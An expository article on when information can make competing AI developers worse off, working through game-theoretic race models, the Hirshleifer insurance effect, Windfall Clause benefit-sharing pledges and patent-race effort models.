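# Negative value of information in competitive AI development

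## Why information can hurt when several parties act on it

The value of information is the expected gain from acting with a piece of information rather than without it, judged before anyone knows its content. This value is never negative for one rational person deciding alone, but it can be negative for several parties whose choices affect one another. Sometimes every party ends up worse off after learning something true. This matters for AI because companies and states are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, and each competitor's beliefs about the race affect how hard it competes.

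Suppose a research group produces a timeline forecast, an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, that is much more precise than any published so far. Governments could use it to prepare. Rival developers could treat it as a reason to agree on limits while there is still time, or as a reason to start racing. Before deciding whether to publish even an accurate forecast, the group has to work out what the developers would do without it, what each would do with it, and what each would expect the others to do.

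### A lone decision-maker cannot lose by learning

In a simple example, a lab with no competitors can either proceed carefully or rush. Proceeding carefully is worth 4 whether powerful AI is near or far, while rushing is worth 6 if it is near and 0 if it is far. (The numbers here and in the two-lab version below are only illustrative.) If near and far are equally likely, rushing is worth 3 on average, so the lab proceeds carefully and gets 4. With a reliable forecast before it chooses, the lab would rush when AI is near and proceed carefully when it is far. It would then average 5, so the forecast is worth 1.

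The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the expected value of information to a decision-maker is never negative if the information is free. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Let f(j, k) be the probability that looking gives result k, multiplied by the expected payoff of act j given k. Someone who decides without looking must pick one act to cover every result, and so expects maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). Someone who looks first can pick a different act for each result, and expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The second amount is never smaller, because the person who looks can ignore the result and choose the same act every time. It is strictly larger unless a single act is best whatever the result. Frank Ramsey had a version of the theorem in an unpublished note from the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

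David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the point to imperfect sources. One source is at least as good as another for every decision a lone person might face if and only if adding noise to the first source's signal could reproduce the second's (as stated in Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003, *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*). This gives "sharper forecast" a precise meaning, and a lone decision-maker always has reason to take the sharper one.

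In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the assumptions behind Good's proof. One is that observing something does not change it. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is. Among rivals, the assumption routinely fails. A lab's situation includes the behaviour of other labs, which may act differently because the lab has gathered information or because they have gathered it too.

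### What changes when others respond

Game theorists predict behaviour in such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. New information can change the equilibrium, and the new one is not necessarily better.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses an old example from economics. Suppose two manufacturers each decide how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they decide at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one of them, the follower, sees the other's output before deciding, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best reply is 3, and the follower earns only 9. The follower would like to have promised to make 4 units whatever it saw. But the follower, as Bertschinger and colleagues put it, "cannot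 credibly ignore" what it sees. Once the leader has made 6 units, making 4 would earn the follower 8 instead of 9, so the leader has no reason to believe the promise.

A rival can do this damage knowing only that somebody has the information, not what it is. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026), which credits the general point to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960, illustrates this with a game. A defender may guess which of two equally likely states holds, or decline to guess, and loses 10 for a wrong guess. Without advice, the defender declines, the attacker picks the move that suits a defender who declines, and the defender gets 3. Then a truthful AI adviser on the defender's side begins privately telling the defender the right answer, which makes guessing the better choice. The attacker doesn't learn the answer but knows the adviser is there,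 so it switches moves, and the defender gets 2.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, showed that better information cannot leave a party worse off in equilibrium if nothing else about the situation changes, including what the others believe about that party. A follower who secretly spied on the leader's output would lose nothing, because the leader, unaware of the spying, would still make 4 units. Publication is nearly the opposite case, because everyone knows that the others can read what is published.

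Bertschinger and colleagues proved that in almost any game, some small change in who observes what leaves a player with less information and a higher expected payoff, unless the modeller restricts which changes to consider. This result does not establish how often realistic news makes players worse off, which has to be worked out by looking at particular games.

### Two labs, Careful or Rush

Give the lab from the first example a rival. The prize is whatever the first developer gains over its rivals. If the prize is far, Careful pays 4 and Rush pays 0, whatever the other lab does. If the prize is near, the payoffs are as follows, with Lab A's first in each pair:

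| Prize near | Lab B: Careful | Lab B: Rush |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A: Careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Lab A: Rush** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A lab that knows the prize is near does better by rushing, whether its rival is careful (it gets 6 instead of 4) or rushing (1 instead of 0). So both labs rush and get 1 each, although both would get 4 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of parties who cannot hold to an outcome they all prefer. A lab that knows the prize is far stays careful.

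Now suppose neither lab knows, and both think the odds are even. Against a careful rival, Careful yields 4 and Rush averages 3. Against a rushing rival, Careful averages 2 and Rush averages 0.5. Careful is better either way, so both labs choose it and each gets 4.

Then somebody publishes a reliable forecast. Half the time the prize turns out to be far, and each lab still gets 4. The other half it turns out to be near, both labs rush, and each gets 1. Each lab's expected payoff is now 2.5. The forecast raised the expected payoff of the lab without a rival by 1, but it lowers that of each of these two labs by 1.5.

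*Relational Communication*, a 2019 paper that draws on the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, offers a way to see why information can hurt. More information adds conditions that an equilibrium has to satisfy. An uninformed lab can't tell the near case, where it would be tempted to rush, from the far case, where it wouldn't, so it stays careful if Careful beats Rush on average across the two. Against a careful rival, Careful wins that comparison by 4 to 3. An informed lab stays careful only if Careful wins in each case separately, and in the near case it loses by 4 to 6.

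A forecast's effect depends on who receives it. Information is public when everyone receives it and knows that everyone else has too, and private when only one party has it. Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 paper *The Private and Social Value of Information* made a similar distinction and showed that advance knowledge can bring its owner a large profit while being worthless to the community. Public news can even do harm if it arrives before people have insured against it. In the Careful/Rush game at even odds, suppose only Lab A gets the forecast. It rushes when the prize is near, stays careful otherwise, and averages 5. Lab B always stays careful and averages 2. Knowing that A has a forecast does not help B, because rushing without one would bring it only 0.5. Giving B the forecast too raises B's average from 2 to 2.5 and lowers A's from 5 to 2.5.

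Each lab wants the forecast whether or not the other has it, but both are worse off when both have it than when neither does. Buying forecasts is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. If a group sells or leaks its estimate to the labs one at a time, each lab will be eager to get it, but that eagerness is not evidence that the information benefits them collectively.

### How the answer depends on what the labs already believe

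The even odds were arbitrary, so let q be the probability that both labs assign to the prize being near. Without news, a lab facing a careful rival earns 6q on average by rushing and 4 by staying careful, so it does better by rushing once q passes 2/3. If the rival rushes, the lab averages q by rushing and 4 − 4q by staying careful, so it does better by staying careful until q reaches 4/5. With a reliable public forecast, each lab averages 4 − 3q, whatever it would have done without one.

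| Chance the prize is near | Without news | Average per lab, no news | Average per lab, public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both careful | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | one rushes, one careful | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | both rush | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Below 2/3, the labs are cautious because they don't know whether the prize is near, so the forecast can only make them less cautious. Above 4/5, both labs are already rushing. The forecast is then worth having, because learning that the prize is far would stop them from rushing needlessly, and learning that it is near would change nothing.

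In the intermediate range of q, one lab rushes and the other stays careful, and they disagree about whether the forecast should be published. At q = 0.7, the rushing lab expects a payoff of 4.2 without the forecast and the careful lab expects 1.2. A public forecast gives each an expected payoff of 1.9, so the rushing lab loses and the careful lab gains. Either lab could be the one that rushes. The game also has an equilibrium in which each lab rushes at random with probability 6 − 4/q, which is about 29% at q = 0.7. In that equilibrium, both labs are better off without the forecast up to q = 16/21 (about 0.76) and better off with it above that.

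Whether to publish a forecast therefore depends about as much on what the labs already believe as on the forecast itself. The case for holding back is strongest when the labs still think the prize is probably some way off and are behaving accordingly. If they are already convinced that it is near and are racing, they have little restraint left to lose. The size of the update also matters. An estimate that would move both labs from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves them careful and does no harm, but one that would move them to 0.85 sets off the race.

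These figures describe the value of a forecast before anyone has read it. A group that has finished its forecast knows the result. At even odds, publishing "far" does no harm, while publishing "near" lowers each lab's payoff from 4 to 1. Publishing only "far" forecasts is difficult, though, because labs that expect to hear from the group may infer "near" from its silence.

The payoffs also count only effects on the labs. The loss from setting off a race is larger than 3 per lab if a rushed system harms people outside the race, and smaller if the public gains from AI arriving sooner.

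### When more information is safe

Information is less likely to do harm in games of pure conflict or pure common interest than in games that mix the two. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, Lehrer and Rosenberg note that receiving more information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff. The information can still hurt the opponent, but it can't hurt both players.

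At the other extreme, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, studied games in which one outcome is best for every party, as when the parties fully share their interests. They proved that this outcome is an equilibrium when the parties have the extra information, and that no equilibrium with less information gives any party more. Conversely, they proved that for any range of possible payoffs in which the parties have to trade off one's gain against another's, there is some game with those payoffs in which a player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Careful/Rush has no outcome that is best for both labs, because when the prize is near, a lab that rushes alone gets 6, which is better for it than anything the two can have together.

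The positive result guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the parties will reach it. If a lone rusher near the prize gets 3 instead of 6 in the example, both labs agree that mutual care, at 4 each, is the best outcome in every case. With no forecast and even odds that the prize is near, Careful is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so mutual rushing is not an equilibrium. If a published forecast reveals that the prize is near, mutual care remains an equilibrium, but mutual rushing becomes one too, because a lab that expects its rival to rush gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful.

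Which of the two outcomes the labs reach depends on whether it is common knowledge that restraint is beneficial. Each lab must know this, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that it knows, and so on. A public announcement can create this common knowledge, but private briefings to each lab generally cannot. In the original version of the game, this distinction didn't matter, because a lab that knew the prize was near wanted to rush whatever it thought its rival knew.

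Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 that a public signal can push people's actions further from the truth if they are keen to coordinate and already have good private information. A widely quoted forecast of AI timelines might have the same effect on labs and investors who mainly want to know what the others believe. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) extends Morris and Shin's work to networks of acquaintances.

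Information can help even parties with conflicting interests. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a standoff in which two parties escalate until one concedes or a disaster ruins both. If each party gets more accurate private information about how much winning is worth to it, and neither becomes more optimistic on average, the standoff is more likely to end peacefully and both do better in expectation. Parties that learn they have little at stake concede sooner, and one concession ends the standoff. Raising the stakes, by contrast, makes both hold out longer. The result requires the two parties' valuations to be independent, so it applies when a lab learns how much it would gain from being first, but not when all the labs learn the same thing about the same prize from a timeline forecast.

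### Three kinds of news

News about AI progress can be about how near the prize is, who is ahead, or how dangerous the technology is, and each kind of information affects the race differently. A single announcement can convey more than one kind. For example, when a lab reports a breakthrough, its rivals learn that the prize is closer than they thought and that they are further behind.

A published model similar to Careful/Rush gives a similar result to the example on nearness. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, with some chance in every round that AGI arrives. Until it does, both collect ordinary returns on their AI work. Suppose that accelerating alone is worth 3, net of the danger, if AGI arrives this round, and that the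 baseline pace brings 1 more in ordinary returns if it does not. Restraint is then stable as long as the chance of arrival stays below one in four per round, and news that raises the estimate above that makes restraint unstable. Both countries always have the same information, so the model does not cover private forecasts.

Learning who is ahead, and by how much, can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. Overall, disaster was less likely when capabilities were public knowledge than when they were private, except in races where a small lead in performance strongly raises the chance of winning.

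Most models agree that greater danger favors restraint. In the RAND report, both countries bear a shared cost if either accelerates. When that cost is smaller than what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When it is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar finding by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms under a common disaster hazard can race perpetually when the risk is low but not when it is high.

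*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines versions of all three in a model of two states that either race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The incentive to race grows with confidence that superintelligence is feasible and is strongest when the states are nearly level. Pausing becomes each state's best choice if it thinks losing control would be bad enough. The range of conditions that favour a pause therefore depends on the assumed 15% risk and on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

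Findings about danger are not always safe to publish. Suppose the same two labs both know that the prize is near, but now a danger costs each of them d if either one rushes. A lone rusher gets 6 − d, so mutual care is stable if the labs expect d to be more than 2. If they think d is equally likely to be 0 or 6, they expect 3, and if they trust each other they both stay careful and get 4. A study that reveals d will find half the time that it is 0, and then both labs rush and get 1. The other half of the time d is 6 and they still stay careful and get 4, so their average payoff falls from 4 to 2.5.

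If the labs instead think there is only a one-in-four chance that the danger d is 4, and that it is otherwise 0, they expect d to be 1. Both then rush, and each expects a payoff of 0. The same kind of study raises the average payoff to 1.75, provided the labs can coordinate on both taking care when the danger proves real.

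## Check whether the news destroys insurance or benefit-sharing

In the examples so far, news did harm by changing how the labs competed. News can also harm parties without changing how they compete, if it reaches them before they have agreed to share the proceeds. Two parties who don't know which of them will win can both gain from agreeing that the winner will compensate the loser. Once they know who will win, that party has no reason to agree.

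Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, though Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with noticing it first. Genetic testing is one example. Hatchondo cites a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% of those interviewed turned down a free test. One reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

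### Private profit from useless forecasts

Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something that will become known anyway, such as next year's weather. Discovery uncovers something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked for it, such as whether a certain alloy can exist. A forecast of which lab will build AGI first, or when, is foreknowledge, while a new method for making AI systems safe is a discovery. Foreknowledge is valuable only because people have it sooner, so its value depends on what they can do with the extra time.

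In Hirshleifer's main example, people can do nothing useful with early news of next year's harvest, because they cannot plant or store corn. Everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year everyone will have 200 if the harvest is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one unit if the harvest is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

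Suppose one trader secretly learns that the harvest will be good. The trader sells claims to 80 units of bad-harvest corn, which are now worthless, for 40 units of today's corn, then trades those for claims to 133 more units of good-harvest corn. This gain comes entirely from the people on the other side of the trades. If everyone learns the news, nobody will buy the worthless claims. Prices change, but each person ends up with the same corn as before.

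Hirshleifer then added planting to the example. Each person can give up one unit today to get 2.5 units next year, but has to choose in advance which kind of harvest to plant for. Without news, everyone plants for a bad harvest because that corn sells for more. If everyone learns that the harvest will be good, they all switch and each has 2.5 more units to eat, so public foreknowledge now has some social value. A trader who learns it secretly still plants for the bad harvest, since claims to that corn still sell for more, and ends up with 137.5 extra units. This private reward is 55 times the social one, even though the secret news does not improve anyone's planting.

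When rewards are this lopsided, people will spend too much on forecasting, and disagreement makes them spend even more. Hirshleifer imagined a horse race that costs $100 to run and is worth $5 to society because it identifies the faster horse. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on their own horse would not pay for the race alone, but several equally confident owners would share the cost. Investors backing different AI labs might pay for a study of which lab is ahead for the same reason. An investor who has already bet on the answer also gains by publicising it, because publication moves the price.

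Economists usually thought that inventors do too little research because others enjoy much of the benefit. Hirshleifer pointed out that early knowledge of an invention gives its inventor a source of profit besides patents. Eli Whitney spent years trying, mostly in vain, to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, but he could have speculated in cotton land instead. Hirshleifer did not claim that such profits are always large enough to replace patents. Their size doesn't depend in any fixed way on how useful the invention is, so they can reward research too much or too little.

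### What a deal made in ignorance is worth

The corn news was harmless when public because everyone started with the same claims. Hirshleifer showed that when people start with different claims, cautious people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

In an illustrative example, two labs have equal chances of winning a race that will bring the winner 100 and the loser 20. Each lab's utility is the square root of what it receives, so an extra unit matters less to a lab that already has a lot. With no deal, a lab's average utility is (10 + 4.47)/2, or about 7.24, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 52.4. If the labs agree beforehand that the winner will hand over 40, each is guaranteed 60. The total is 120 either way, but each lab would pay up to 7.6 for the agreement because it removes the risk.

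A forecast that reveals the winner before the two sides sign rules out the deal. The winner keeps 100 and the loser gets 20, so the prospect is again worth 52.4 when judged before anyone hears the forecast.

Most forecasts are less certain than that. Suppose one gives Lab A an 80% chance of winning. Lab A's expected payoff is then 84 (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) and Lab B's is 36. The labs can still insure each other at the new odds, so that A receives 84 and B receives 36 whoever wins. But before the forecast, each lab was equally likely to be favoured, so its expected utility was (9.17 + 6)/2, or about 7.58, equivalent to a sure 57.5. The late deal removes only the risk that remains after the forecast, so each lab still bears the risk that the forecast will favour the other.

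| Favoured lab's chance of winning | Favoured lab's insured amount | Other lab's insured amount | Value to each lab before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 68 | 52 | 59.7 |
| 80% | 84 | 36 | 57.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 52.4 |

A small update does little harm if the labs are willing to change the terms, but it can end the deal if equal shares are the only terms on offer. A lab would rather gamble than accept a sure 60 once its chance of winning passes about 59%. With equal shares fixed, a forecast of 60% would therefore lower the value to each lab by 7.6, compared with 0.3 if the terms could change.

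### Pledges to share the gains from AI

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) apply this reasoning to AI in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Since most people value each extra dollar less as they get richer, nearly everyone should favour some insurance-like scheme that redistributes part of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

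*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a scheme of roughly this kind. An AI company would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world product, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign the clause before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall.

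Signing the clause has a much lower expected cost before a company learns that it is likely to owe money. *The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. If the company earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year. After discounting for time and for the 99% chance of owing nothing, the paper puts the cost of signing today at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If a forecast raised the company's chance to 50% and changed nothing else, signing would cost it about $32 billion.

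News can also weaken the legal case for signing. American courts judge a corporate donation by what directors could expect when they approved it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax. Directors can defend an expensive pledge that will probably never fall due, but their defense would be harder if news had made payment likely before they signed.

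The clause pays humanity broadly, whereas the two-lab deal pays the losing lab. It mainly insures outsiders, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation. Whether anyone makes a windfall matters more to them than which lab does, so a timeline forecast can undermine the clause even if it doesn't indicate which lab will win. The two-lab deal is less vulnerable to timeline forecasts. If both labs learn that AGI is five years away but their chances are still even, they can still split the proceeds equally. News about which lab is ahead, and by how much, undermines that deal.

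Some later proposals rely on ownership instead of promises. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, includes an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. According to OraCore's *OpenAI's public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*, OpenAI has proposed a national version, a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns to all US citizens. A fund that owns shares in many companies doesn't have to guess the winner or rely on its generosity. But it has to buy early, because once investors know who will win, the share price already includes most of the windfall. OpenAI's version would also leave everyone outside the United States uninsured.

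Competition law may slow efforts to get rivals to sign early. *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises developers not to encourage others to sign a Windfall Clause, because doing so might violate it.

### Why a known leader might still sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) compares clauses signed before and after labs learn each other's capabilities, and finds that labs often have more reason to sign afterwards. In the model, precautions slow a lab down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster that destroys everyone's gains. A pledge to share the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so labs have less reason to skip precautions. A lab that knows it is ahead doesn't need insurance against losing, but it may still give up part of the prize to make the race safer.

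How much of the prize the leading lab will pledge to give up depends on how dangerous its position is. Suppose it values a donated dollar at 50 cents. In the model, if it faces a 50% chance of disaster, its best pledge is two-thirds of the prize. That eliminates the danger and raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.67, where 1 is the full value of winning safely. If the chance of disaster is only 10%, its best pledge is about 18%, and it gains less than 0.01. A leader far enough ahead to be safe already would pledge nothing.

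News of a wide gap calms the race in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. But it also removes the leader's last reason to share the proceeds, and may end negotiations over them.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that a lab that signed early would rather keep the clause than have none, which would make early promises credible, but their formulas don't support this in every case. In their baseline example, labs will sign away the whole prize early on if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. Suppose a lab that values it at 60 cents signs, then discovers that it is well ahead and would face only a 10% chance of disaster without the clause. It expects a payoff of 0.6 with the clause and 0.9 without it, so it would want to drop the clause.

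### When there is no insurance to lose

News can't prevent a deal that the parties have already signed. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people trade both before and after news arrives, in which case the news leaves them no worse off. The US Federal Reserve normally announces interest-rate decisions on scheduled dates, but it made two surprise cuts in early 2001. According to Hatchondo, Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures the day before scheduled meetings, but not before the surprise cuts. If some of that trading was people insuring themselves, they had no chance to do so before the surprise cuts. A forecaster who announces a publication date in advance gives others a similar chance to insure themselves, but an agreement between AI companies or governments takes far longer to negotiate than a futures trade.

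The news may also be useful enough to make up for the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) models how public information affects people who have no formal insurance contracts. The information helps them prepare for shocks but makes it harder to share risk through the market. When sharing risk works better than preparing, even free and perfectly accurate information does harm. In the two-lab example, naming the winner early does no net harm if the warning helps the loser end up with about 30 instead of 20. Gaballo and Ordoñez also found that people share too little risk even without the information, because each ignores the benefit to everyone else. Withholding a forecast therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time to reach an agreement.

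Parties that don't mind risk have no insurance to lose. A lab that values every unit equally is indifferent between a sure 60 and an even chance of 100 or 20. An investor who owns shares in both labs is close to this position. But the harm disappears only if both sides are indifferent to risk. Hatchondo cites a result by Edward Schlee that better public information typically leaves everyone worse off when only some of the parties are risk-neutral, since those parties could have sold insurance to the others. A government that cares only about being first is a different case, because it would place no value on compensation for coming second.

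The labs in the example also agreed about the odds. If each were instead privately convinced that it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 79 to give up the gamble, and they would have only 120 to share. A credible public forecast that their chances are even would make a deal possible. Hatchondo found something similar in a model of a financial market, where more precise information brings people's beliefs closer together and can increase risk-sharing overall.

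Finally, a promise that nobody can enforce provides no insurance. If the winning lab would never hand over the 40, then naming the winner in advance destroys no insurance. If there is an even chance that it would pay, the news leaves each lab worse off by about 3.8 instead of 7.6. In a 2020 critique later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike doubted that a Windfall Clause would hold. Leike argued that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. Even a clause that cost $10 million to draft would have to withstand an opponent with a million times the budget. One reader replied that extra legal spending brings diminishing returns, so the outcome would depend more on the judge and the evidence.

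Governments may have no court to enforce their promises to each other. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States offer other countries some of the benefits of AI in return for safety commitments, and suggests backing such promises with treaties, inspections and valuable assets held in escrow. It also warns that these methods could stop working once one country's AI is so powerful that the country can break almost any agreement with little consequence. Countries that expect this could refuse to sign even while the race is still undecided.

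## Estimate how effort changes when the prize looks nearer

If labs have not agreed to share the prize, the winner gains the full difference between winning and losing. News that the prize is nearer than a lab thought therefore gives the lab a reason to work harder. Economists estimate how much harder using models of patent races, in which firms spend money to be first with an invention and the losers get nothing.

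### Buying a chance of finishing first

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed that the more a firm spends on research, the higher its chance of success each year, though nobody knows when success will come. In Loury's model, firms pay the whole cost at the start. In Lee and Wilde's (1980) reply, also called *Market structure and innovation*, they keep paying until one of them wins.

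An illustrative race between two labs follows Lee and Wilde. Each lab's expected payoff is

(hV − kh²/2) / (h + h′ + r)

Here h is the lab's chance per year of finishing, h′ is its rival's, V is the value of the prize, and r is the lab's discount rate. The lab spends kh²/2 a year, so k measures how expensive speed is, and doubling h quadruples the cost. The numerator is the lab's expected gain in each year of the race, which is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs. Dividing by h + h′ + r turns that yearly gain into a total, because the race ends at rate h + h′ and the lab discounts later years at rate r.

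Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the lab's best reply to its rival:

kh²/2 + kh(h′ + r) = V(h′ + r)

The labs are identical, so in equilibrium h′ = h. Writing v for V/k, the condition becomes 3h²/2 + (r − v)h − rv = 0, and its positive solution is

h = [v − r + √((v − r)² + 6rv)] / 3

With r = 0.05 and v = 0.2, each lab chooses a completion rate of about 0.146 a year, and the first lab finishes after 3.4 years on average. A lab with no rival would choose a rate of 0.10. Labs work faster when they compete because a rival could end the race in any year.

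Lee and Wilde found that more rivalry always raises a firm's effort in this kind of model, whereas Loury had found that each firm spends less as rivals are added, although the invention still arrives sooner. The results differ because Loury's firms pay up front, while Lee and Wilde's pay as they go. A faster rival makes an up-front investment more likely to be wasted, but it also shortens the time over which a firm that pays as it goes must keep spending. A data centre ordered years ahead resembles Loury's costs, while salaries and rented computing resemble Lee and Wilde's. News that a rival has sped up could therefore raise or lower a lab's effort. News that the prize is worth more raises effort in both models.

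### What the labs would choose together

If the two labs could set a common h to maximise their total payoff, they would solve h² + rh − rv = 0, which gives

h = [√(r² + 4rv) − r] / 2

That is about 0.078 a year in the example, roughly half of what they choose as rivals. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that such gaps arise because a firm values winning the full prize, while a planner counts only how much sooner the discovery comes than it otherwise would have. Some of what a lab gains by speeding up comes at the expense of its rival's chance of winning.

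Effort depends on V and k only through their ratio, so a forecast that the goal is easier to reach (lower k) affects the pace in the same way as a forecast that it is more valuable (higher V).

| V/k | Lab with no rival | Each of two rivals | Each lab under joint choice | Excess effort per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.078 | 0.068 |
| 0.4 | 0.156 | 0.281 | 0.119 | 0.162 |

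Doubling V/k nearly doubles the rivals' effort but raises the joint choice by only about half, so the excess grows by a factor of 2.4. If the news is that k has halved, part of the increase requires no extra spending, because the same spending now produces a rate of 0.206. The rest comes from spending, which rises from 5.3% of the prize a year to 9.9%. Under joint choice, it would rise only from 1.5% to 1.8%.

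The gap depends heavily on how patient the labs are, because patient labs have little reason to hurry except competition with each other. With V/k at 0.2 and a discount rate of 1% instead of 5%, the rivals would still choose 0.136, but together they would choose only 0.04.

### More excess effort does not make the forecast harmful

A forecast can also show that the prize is far off, in which case the labs slow down. Suppose k is 500 and the prize is equally likely to be worth 100 or 200. Without a forecast, the labs act as if it were worth 150, so each chooses an effort of 0.2135 and expects a payoff of 43.2. With a public forecast, each chooses 0.146 when the prize is worth 100 and 0.281 when it is worth 200, which averages 0.2133, and expects 43.4. The forecast leaves average effort almost unchanged and makes both labs slightly better off.

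This is true for any values of V, k and r. In equilibrium each lab's payoff is V − kh, and h rises less steeply as V grows, so varying V around its average can only raise the expected payoff. The same holds for uncertainty about k if the labs have to set their pace before they learn k. In the Careful/Rush game, a forecast did harm because it switched both labs from one choice to a very different one. Here the labs adjust gradually, so a group worried about publishing needs another reason to expect harm.

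The forecast could make the race more dangerous for outsiders. If the chance of a serious accident over the whole race grew with the square of each lab's effort, the forecast would raise that chance by about 10% on average, because it would add more danger in the fast case than it would remove in the slow one. If the chance grew only in proportion to effort, the forecast would make almost no difference on average.

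### Learning whether the goal can be reached

The labs in the basic model know that enough effort will eventually succeed. If they were unsure of that, a rival's success would be good news as well as bad. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a race with an intermediate stage of unknown difficulty. When one firm completes that stage, the other falls further behind but also learns that the stage may be easier than it thought.

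Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of winning if the goal is feasible. A rival's breakthrough then proves the goal feasible but cuts the lab's chance to 25%. If the lab had put the odds of feasibility at 20%, its overall chance of winning rises from 10% to 25%. If it had put them at 90%, its chance falls from 45% to 25%. In this example, the breakthrough encourages labs that had put the odds below 50% and discourages those that had put them higher.

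Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* shows that, in a one-stage race where the goal may be impossible, a firm's research intensity equals what it would choose if it knew the goal was possible, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to that. This probability falls as time passes without success. If two labs start at 50% and each works at a rate of 0.146, five years without success lower the probability to about 19%. By Hussain's rule, convincing news that the goal is possible would then raise effort about fivefold, far more than doubling V/k did in the basic race.

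False news can have the same effect for a while. Hussain gives the example of cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, hurrying to beat a rival team, announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the experiment, most failed, and research tapered off.

Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that adding firms tends to raise effort at any given level of belief, but also changes how quickly beliefs shift. Firms lose confidence faster when they have more rivals, because each rival's failure is further evidence that the problem is hard. In Hussain's model, a crowded race therefore starts faster and ends up slower.

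Choi assumed that firms see each other's successes. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, let firms hide a first-stage success. A firm that discloses it collects a reward for that stage but lets its rival start on the second. In equilibrium, firms disclose early successes, conceal later ones, and eventually quit if they have found nothing. Close to the quitting point, a successful firm stays silent, hoping its rival will soon give up and leave it both rewards. A silent rival may therefore have succeeded, and a forecaster who reads silence as failure will underestimate how near the goal is.

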